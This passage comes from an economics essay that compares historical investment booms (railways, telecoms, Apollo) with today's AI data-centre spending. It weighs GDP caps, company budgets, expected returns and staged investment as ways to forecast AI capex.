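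In this case, outside money clearly stopped while there was still track to lay. But Virginia Tech's *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880* treats the bank's failure as much as a symptom as a cause of the depression that followed and lasted until 1879. Ulmer (1954), in *Long Cycles*, found that long waves of railway investment peaked during or soon after unusually severe downturns in business generally. His figures begin only in the 1870s, but they suggest that American railways seldom lost their funding while the rest of the economy was thriving.

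The bust left many railways bankrupt, but investors eventually returned. According to Ulmer, investment reached its low point in the mid-1870s and then recovered. By 1914, more than $10 billion of railway bonds were outstanding.

### American telecoms from 1996 to 2001

In 1996 a new law opened American telecoms to more competition, and companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously. Capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. It grew about 21% a year, compared with about 70% recently for the hyperscalers. At its peak, this spending was about 1.2% of US GDP.

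Debt paid for much of the telecom boom. The industry's debt is usually given as $1 trillion, but Noam (2006) makes clear that this was a worldwide total. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, written during the bust, puts the debt at $650 billion and describes "cash and credit drying up".

Telecom spending fell by about 25% in 2001, and by 2002 it was down to $49 billion, 60% below its peak. The World Bank counts 23 bankruptcies, including WorldCom's in 2002, the largest in American history until then.

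Lenders stopped funding communications companies mainly because the networks had too few paying customers. Companies were using only 2.7% of their fibre-optic lines in 2002. McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* attributes the surge in spending in 2000 to the communications companies' overly optimistic profit forecasts.

A shortage of savings across the economy does not explain this bust well. Such a shortage should have hurt other buyers of computers and software too, but Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in information technology spending in 2001.

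The telecom boom gave the public cheap communications. High-speed internet connections in American homes rose from 2 million in 2000 to 74 million in 2010, while the country's total telecom bill shrank. Fortune (2011) reported an analyst's estimate that the networks had destroyed nearly $200 billion of their investors' wealth over the same decade.

### Why the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor guides

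The two government projects behind the 1% cap were small compared with the railway booms. The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% for Apollo is probably closer to the entire budget of NASA, the American space agency. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* calculates that three of every five dollars spent on space went to Apollo and related programmes.

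Taxes and government borrowing paid for both projects, and neither project came close to exhausting them. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%. By contrast, the five hyperscalers spent 115% of their operating cash flow on capex in the third quarter. A government can raise far more than these projects used when it needs to. In 1814, while fighting Napoleon, the British government spent £107 million, a third of it borrowed, in an economy of about £300 million. In the 1840s, supporters of the railways cited this as proof that the country could afford to build them.

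Congress approved Apollo's funding one year at a time. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that NASA's head, James Webb, tried to commit Congress and the president to long-term funding, with little success. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s and fell sharply before anyone had landed on the Moon. The official budget proposal of 1973 stated that Apollo had achieved its objectives and needed no more funding.

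Legislators decide whether a goal is still worth its cost to taxpayers, but lenders care about whether they will be repaid. A profitable industry can therefore spend more than 0.4% of GDP for decades, while an unprofitable one may lose its funding long before its spending reaches that share.

### Is there a common ceiling?

The private booms peaked at between about 1.2% of GDP for telecoms and 7.3% for British railways, a range that is hard to reconcile with a single cap. Aldasoro and colleagues found in January that Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as the AI boom was then.

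A chart by the fund manager Vanguard supports the idea of a GDP cap more strongly. It shows how much each boom raised its industry's share of US GDP. Railways and post-war car manufacturing each added about 1.3 percentage points, while telecoms and oil and gas each added about 1.2. AI had added about 1.1 points in less than four years.

Four American booms stopped at similar levels, which is weak evidence of a limit on how much an economy like America's will shift into one industry. The four cases were picked for a chart, and the figures depend heavily on what each category includes. By Doms's narrower count, for example, telecom spending rose by only about 0.6 points. AI will soon provide a better test, because on recent trends it should pass 1.3 points within months.

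The size of a boom also doesn't reliably predict how much damage follows when it ends. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company spends to improve its own chances without considering the harm to its rivals, so together they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, partly because struggling companies all have to sell the same specialised hardware. Yet among the earlier booms Aldasoro and colleagues compared, economic growth slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP.

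These three booms give limited support to the view that financing is the first limit. They are too few to establish a rule, and only the telecom bust clearly began inside the industry. In 1847 and 1873, funding failed when credit was scarce far beyond the railways. An economy-wide limit would also leave lenders with no more to lend, so a financing failure doesn't prove that the economy could have supported more investment. But each economy could support at least the investment it reached at the peak, which in Britain was 7.3% of GDP.

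### How the hyperscalers differ

The railway and telecom companies depended on outside money from the start or soon after. The hyperscalers began their expansion with large profits and little debt, and outside money pays for only part of it. If the five companies had not borrowed, sold shares or drawn on their savings in the third quarter, their capex would have been about 21% lower, compared with the 60% fall in telecom spending.

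Smaller companies that build data centres on credit and AI developers that pay for computing with investors' money are much more like the railways. Their lenders may also be vulnerable, as Cooke's bank was. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS had observed some private lending funds open to ordinary investors receiving so many withdrawal requests that they had to sell assets.

Even the hyperscalers have made promises that resemble calls on railway shares. Alphabet's purchase commitments, for example, will fall due even if its investors lose enthusiasm. If funding tightened, new orders would therefore fall first, while total spending might stay high for a year or two, as railway spending did in Britain after 1847.

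The hyperscalers also have customers waiting for capacity, whereas the telecom companies had laid fibre that almost no one was using. That makes a sudden collapse in spending less likely for now. But CFO Dive reports that capex is higher relative to depreciation than at the dot-com peak, so it is not yet clear whether a great deal of new capacity can earn back its cost.

If demand for AI failed, the aftermath would differ from earlier busts because chips wear out much faster than railway track or fibre. Telecom companies with idle fibre could go for years without laying more. A data centre owner with idle chips would have to replace them within a few years or leave the business, so excess capacity would disappear sooner and spending could recover earlier. The public would also be left with less, mostly buildings and power connections.

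## Should forecasts model willingness to spend as a share of GDP at all?

Earlier private booms peaked at anywhere from 1.2% to 7.3% of GDP, so forecasters can't derive a single cap from history. The rules below are other ways to estimate spending. They differ mainly in who decides how much to spend and what stops them from spending more.

| Rule | How it sets the most that anyone will spend |
| --- | --- |
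| GDP cap | A fixed percentage of national or world output |
| Company budget | Operating cash flow plus whatever lenders and shareholders will add |
| Expected return | The amount at which one more dollar would only just earn its cost |
| Economy-wide optimum | The amount that would make a whole society best off over time |
| Staged investment | A multiple of the last round, once investors have seen what it earned |

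### A GDP cap with a wake-up

In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest training run climbs steadily towards 1% of US GDP. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, expected a more sudden rise. In the *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023), he modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to all of it. He thought governments and technology companies would at some point "wake up" to the trillions of dollars a year that AI could produce, and then raise spending as fast as they could.

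Davidson guessed that the world's supply of chips could grow by about 25% a year after the wake-up. He based this on how quickly countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, how fast the chipmaker TSMC had grown, and how long it takes to build a chip factory. Developers could also put a rising fraction of the world's chips into one training run. Together, these would multiply spending on the largest run by about 2.6 each year. Once that run used a tenth of the world's computing, which Davidson considered the realistic maximum, spending on it would grow by only about 25% a year.

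This model caps annual spending on all computing at 10% of world output. Davidson reasoned that about 60% of GDP goes to wages, and that people might pay a comparable amount for chips that did the work of human brains. He reduced the figure to 10% to allow for other costs and for the possibility that AI work would be cheaper. If a single training run can use a tenth of the computing, spending on that run is limited to 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's limit.

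This version improves on a plain cap because it separates how fast spending can grow from the level at which it stops. Davidson argued that chip production, not willingness to pay, would limit how fast spending grew after the wake-up. The memory shortages and late deliveries of 2026 give that argument some support.

Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, which was much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* called that date far too conservative soon after the report appeared. If any year counts as the wake-up, it was about 2024. The five hyperscalers' capex was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

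The model also leaves out companies' need to make a profit. When a reader asked about this, Davidson called it a significant weakness. He acknowledged that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for much larger training runs, no matter how many people had recognized AI's potential.

### A company budget

The rule that best fits the events of 2026 adds up the money that companies can get:

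capex = operating cash flow + new debt + new shares

A company's sales limit its operating cash flow, its credit rating limits how much it can borrow cheaply, and its share price limits how much it can raise by selling stock. It can also draw on savings for a year or two.

The July prediction that capex could grow no faster than operating cash flow relied on a strict version of the financing limit, in which companies raise no outside money. That version failed within months. The fuller version is closer to the approach of Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, who treats AI as a building programme that somebody has to finance (Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*). Wachter and Wachter report that he forecasts 200 gigawatts of data centre capacity and puts the cost as high as $40 billion per gigawatt. At that upper figure, the total would be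 $8 trillion, about ten years of the five hyperscalers' present operating cash flow.

Forecasters can check every part of a company budget against accounts published a few months later, but they can't check a GDP cap until spending has stopped at it.

### Both rules on the same numbers

Suppose the AI industry spends $1 trillion a year on capex and its operations bring in exactly that much. Capex then grows by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, as on the June trend. US GDP starts at $33.3 trillion and grows by 5% a year in current dollars. After two and a half years,

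capex = $1 trillion × 1.70^2.5 ≈ $3.8 trillion

operating cash flow = $1 trillion × 1.23^2.5 ≈ $1.7 trillion

US GDP = $33.3 trillion × 1.05^2.5 ≈ $37.7 trillion

Capex has reached 10% of US GDP, and the companies need $2.1 trillion a year in outside funding, or 55% of their spending. Even if their operating cash flow grew by 40% a year, they would still need outside funding for 38% of their spending.

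This simplified baseline treats the industry as one company, leaves out leases and interest, and assumes that cash flow grows at the same rate however much the companies build. It also starts with capex equal to operating cash flow, whereas the five hyperscalers' capex was already 15% above their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

With a GDP cap of 10%, spending follows the 70% trend for two and a half years and then grows with the economy. To get a path from the company budget, suppose that outside money is limited as follows:

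- The companies start with $500 billion of debt after subtracting their cash.
- Lenders let that net debt rise to one year's operating cash flow, the lower end of FactSet's range for a downgrade if operating cash flow stands in for EBITDA.
- Shareholders buy up to $100 billion of new stock a year.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex with a 10% GDP cap | Capex with limited outside money | Limited capex as a share of US GDP |
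| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.00 trillion | $1.00 trillion | $1.00 trillion | 3.0% |
| 1 | $1.23 trillion | $1.70 trillion | $1.70 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2 | $1.51 trillion | $2.89 trillion | $2.26 trillion | 6.1% |
| 3 | $1.86 trillion | $3.86 trillion | $2.31 trillion | 6.0% |
| 4 | $2.29 trillion | $4.05 trillion | $2.82 trillion | 7.0% |
| 5 | $2.82 trillion | $4.25 trillion | $3.44 trillion | 8.1% |

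The company limit makes no difference in the first year because the companies have room to borrow. They use up that room in the second year, and capex growth falls from 70% to 33%, then to 2% in the third year. After that, capex grows by about 22% a year because the companies can borrow more only as their cash flow rises.

With outside money limited, capex passes 10% of GDP in the seventh year. If spending can't exceed that share, the GDP cap starts to restrict it then, about four years later than it would without the limit on outside money. The two limits can therefore restrict spending one after the other, and a forecast with only a GDP cap would miss several years of slower growth.

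The path of capex depends heavily on how much debt lenders allow, and a higher limit delays the slowdown but makes it sharper. If lenders let net debt rise to one and a half years' operating cash flow, the companies can stay on the 70% trend for the second year as well. Capex then falls by 10% in the third year, because the companies have used nearly all of the extra borrowing capacity at once.

Lenders can also change how much they are willing to lend. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes a loop in which long-term customer commitments support the value of AI companies, higher values let them borrow more, and the borrowed money pays for more data centres. This loop can also run in reverse. Suppose lenders allow debt of one and a half years' cash flow in the second year of the example but only one year's cash flow in the third. If the companies repay enough debt to get under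 the new limit, capex falls 42%, from $2.89 trillion to about $1.67 trillion, even though operating cash flow still grows 23%.

The main difficulty with a company budget is that it depends on estimates of what lenders and shareholders will accept, and those estimates can change faster than any company's sales. By contrast, a forecaster who uses a GDP cap at least knows roughly what GDP will be.

### How company borrowing reaches the economy's limit

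Outside money has to come from somebody's savings. For one company this hardly matters, because Meta can borrow $25 billion without noticeably reducing what is left for everyone else. For a whole industry, the amount available is

outside money for AI = everyone else's saving − everyone else's investment − government deficit + money from abroad

AI companies can get more money only if households save more, other companies build less, the government borrows less, or foreigners send more money. Higher interest rates encourage most of these changes.

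Cash that a company earns and keeps is part of national saving. When Alphabet stopped buying back shares, its shareholders had less cash to invest elsewhere, so AI spending was already drawing on the economy's savings before Alphabet borrowed to fund it. Once capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, the industry has to attract other people's savings.

In the baseline without limits, the industry needs $2.1 trillion of outside money after two and a half years, or 5.5% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter estimate that all US private fixed investment, including houses, factories and machinery, will be about $5.7 trillion in 2027, or 17.6% of GDP. If investment stayed at that share of GDP, the industry would need outside money equal to nearly a third of all US private fixed investment. The comparison is rough because the companies also build and raise money abroad.

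Bond markets would also have to grow. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that $4 trillion of new AI debt over five years would expand the US corporate bond market by 34% (*The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*). The baseline would need that much outside money in a little over three years.

At that scale, a company's borrowing limit depends less on its own finances. Lenders might consider Amazon safe and still demand a much higher yield, because they would have to sell other bonds to buy Amazon's. A limit that began with particular companies would then be economy-wide, even if each company still experienced it as a failed bond sale or an expensive loan.

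In the version with limited outside funding, the companies never raise more than about 2% of GDP in a year. Lenders worried about the companies' credit therefore stop lending before the borrowing puts much pressure on national saving. National saving becomes the tighter constraint only if lenders stay confident for longer or the government is borrowing heavily at the same time.

Chipmakers and foreign suppliers save some of the money spent on AI, which adds to the savings available for investment. This makes it hard to estimate the percentage of GDP at which savings would run short.

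### What current spending implies about profits

Cotra suggested in 2020 that forecasters could use expected profit to calculate how much a rational firm should invest. Wachter and Wachter instead take the investment as given and ask how productive AI must become to justify it.

In one model, a company adds AI capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough each year to cover the return investors require plus the value the equipment loses. With an assumed required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, that dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies in the model want twice as much capital.

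The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they had $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion, of AI capital before the boom. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Part of that replaces equipment and the rest closes the gap between the capital the companies had and the capital they now want:

productivity factor = ($2,452 billion / $620 billion + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

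The 0.75 and 1.75 allow for four years of depreciation. On these assumptions, the companies will lose money unless the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the other half continued unchanged, the sector would have to become about 4.4 times as productive.

The economists then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance.

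| Further jumps | Chance | AI's share of output by 2030 | Addition to GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

AI's share of output was about 3% before the boom. The table shows what companies' spending would imply if they were right about AI, so it isn't evidence that they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or may each expect to win a market that only one can win.

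They also estimate the effect on interest rates. People who expect to be richer save less, which pushes rates up, while uncertainty about the boom makes them want safe assets, which holds rates down. In a distant limit where AI makes up nearly the whole economy, and with moderate aversion to risk, the interest rate on a completely safe loan rises by about half a percentage point, and the extra return that shareholders demand for bearing risk rises by about three points. With no further jumps by 2030, the safe rate rises by less than 0.2 points and the extra return barely changes.

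In this model, even the larger increases in a company's required return would do little to stop AI investment. If the required return rose by 3.5 percentage points, each dollar of capital would have to earn 43.5 cents a year instead of 40, and the company would want about 12% less capital.

An expected-return rule can predict a fall in spending, which a forecaster who assumed steady growth up to a GDP cap would miss. If no further jump arrives, yearly investment settles at $441 billion after 2030, well below the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter report as the forecast for 2026.

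But the rule is little help in judging who could pay for the best case. In the simplest version of the model, a jump in 2029 raises that year's investment to $5.8 trillion, slightly more than the country's total private fixed investment in 2027. Wachter and Wachter smooth this out by letting companies close a third of the gap each year. They still assume that global investors will supply as much capital as companies want at the required return, and that financing adjusts "frictionlessly".

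This assumption also affects how to read the factor of 2.7. A company that can't raise all the money it wants will invest less than its expectations justify, so its capex understates its optimism. Applied to individual companies, the method gives a factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle is the hyperscaler with the least room to borrow, so its managers may expect even more than the 6.1 implies. But the figure may also be high just because Oracle was spending so little in 2022.

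### What a whole society would choose

A forecaster could ask how much an economy should spend on AI if raising the money were not a constraint. Epoch AI built a model called GATE to study this and related questions. In it, a "social planner" divides the world's output between consumption now and investment to allow more consumption later. More computing lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can then invest part of the increase in more computing.

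In Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025), the planner may put over 10% of world output into computing long before AI produces much. Automating most work is so valuable in the model that doing it sooner justifies a large sacrifice. On the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI called that result unrealistic and advised against using the model's outputs as precise predictions.

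GATE gives a reason to model spending as a share of output. If computing can replace labour across the economy, the best amount to spend depends on the economy's size. GATE also lets the share change as AI improves, whereas a fixed cap of 1% or 10% stays the same regardless of what the spending achieves.

The planner controls everyone's income, though, so it never has to borrow and can't go bankrupt. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper on GATE that they used a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". An optional setting lowers investment by making the planner uncertain about how much computing automation will require. Another makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, but neither setting adds lenders who must be repaid.

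Suppose a $100 billion data centre would bring society $150 billion of benefits, but competition would limit its owner's revenue to $80 billion. The planner would build it because society gains $50 billion. A company would lose $20 billion, so its lenders should refuse to fund it. The more of AI's benefits competition passes on to customers, the further private spending will fall below what the planner would choose.

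The 10% in GATE is a share of world output, and equals more than 30% of US GDP. Under the baseline, AI capex would take nearly five years to reach that level, and companies would then need outside funding for almost four-fifths of the spending.

### Investing one step at a time

In 2025 Epoch AI also published an argument against spending on anything like the planner's scale. According to this argument, GATE's result that investing $25 trillion in AI at once would be optimal is dubious, and investors would scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time. They would see what the new computing earned before paying for the next step.

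Larger expansions take longer because they require building larger facilities. A developer could rent $30 million of chips almost immediately. Epoch AI estimated that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A $300 billion expansion would require a new chip factory, which it estimated takes four to five years to build. Its best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

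In the strictest version, investors don't start the next step until the last one is running. If each tenfold step takes *L* years,

yearly growth factor = 10^(1/*L*)

Spending can grow 3.2 times a year if a tenfold increase takes two years, but only 1.6 times a year if it takes five. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing and that this was growing 2.2 times a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer waits moved the date to about 2035.

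Cautious investors do behave this way, but companies in 2026 have not been that cautious. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in October that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025 (EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*). It expected spending to grow another 60% in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 50% (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Part of the increase comes from higher component prices, so the amount of computing is growing more slowly than spending.

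Companies have kept spending partly by committing to the next round of investment before the last one is finished. Alphabet's purchase commitments and the hyperscalers' future leases run years ahead of any evidence about what the machines will earn. Companies can also learn what their machines earn sooner than Epoch AI assumed, because customers rent new servers within months and the price of older chips is public. Some contracts do proceed in steps, such as Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion.

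Epoch AI was writing about the computing available to one AI developer, not total capex, so the test isn't exact. It later estimated that OpenAI's computing was still growing about fourfold a year, so there is no sign yet of the slowdown. The longest waits should be for new chip factories, and these waits will affect the late 2020s more than 2026.

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov made a related argument based on the cost of the largest training systems. Such a system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the one OpenAI was due to use in 2026 would cost $22–28 billion. At the same rate of increase, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was just about possible, but argued that funding could not keep up this pace beyond about 2029 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

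If funding stopped growing, better chips alone would multiply a system's computing power by about 1.4 each year, compared with 3.55 while funding was growing. Nesov estimates that computing power for the largest systems will have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

The 2028 system on Nesov's path looks easier to fund now than it did when he wrote. He assumed that a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion of capex a year, but Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. That exceeds the system's projected cost, though Amazon spreads the money across many sites and customers. The $770 billion system would still cost about as much as the five hyperscalers' entire capex this year.

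The commercial condition is also closer to being met. Nesov estimated that a product of modest use to everyone in the world would earn its owner about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already almost half that in May. However, $100 billion of revenue would not support a $770 billion system, so his claim about the years after 2029 remains untested. Like Epoch AI's argument, his claim is about what investors will pay for after seeing results, which can't be determined from a company's latest accounts or its country's GDP.

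### Why keep a GDP cap

A twenty-year forecast of company budgets has to slow their growth at some point, and the size of the economy is the obvious guide. If the baseline's operating cash flow grew by 23% a year for that long, it would reach $63 trillion a year, or about 70% of US GDP. No industry could collect that much, because its customers also have to pay for food and housing.

Today's balance sheets will also be irrelevant by the 2040s. Twenty years ago Facebook was two years old, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't exist. New companies may build most of the data centres of the 2040s, and some of today's hyperscalers may be gone. GDP will still measure the income available to pay for AI, whichever companies do the spending.

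A government that regarded AI as vital to its defence could keep spending on it after private lenders had stopped. A forecast based on company finances omits that money, while one that caps spending as a share of GDP at least accounts for it, by limiting it to what the economy can support through taxes and borrowing.

A GDP cap is also simple, which makes disagreements easy to see. Two forecasters who choose 1% and 10% can quickly calculate how much the difference matters. If spending grows 70% a year, it reaches the higher cap between four and five years after the lower one. A detailed model of debt, shares and profits may depend on guesses that are just as uncertain but harder to see, because they are spread across a dozen assumptions.

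Forecasts are usually not careful enough with the percentage. They should state whether it is a share of US or world GDP, and whether it covers one training run, like Cotra's 1%, or all computing, like Davidson's 10%. GDP may also depend on AI. If AI added 20% to GDP by 2030, as in Wachter and Wachter's middle case, a cap set at a fixed percentage of GDP would allow 20% more spending.

For a two-year forecast, company budgets are a better guide than a share of GDP. Companies have already ordered much of what they will install by the end of 2028, and their cash flow, credit ratings and recent bond sales give reasonable estimates of how much more they can fund. In the baseline, a cap of 10% of GDP has no effect during those two years, so a forecaster who relied on it would just be extending the trend.

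For a twenty-year forecast, a GDP cap is more useful, preferably as a range. Expected returns should then decide whether spending gets anywhere near it. Between those horizons, a forecaster can use both limits and take whichever is lowest each year:

spending = the smallest of (what companies expect to pay off, what they can fund, the cap × GDP)

The second term needs updating every quarter because it can fall by half in a credit scare. In forecasts more than about five years ahead, it should depend on how much the whole economy saves instead of on particular companies' finances.
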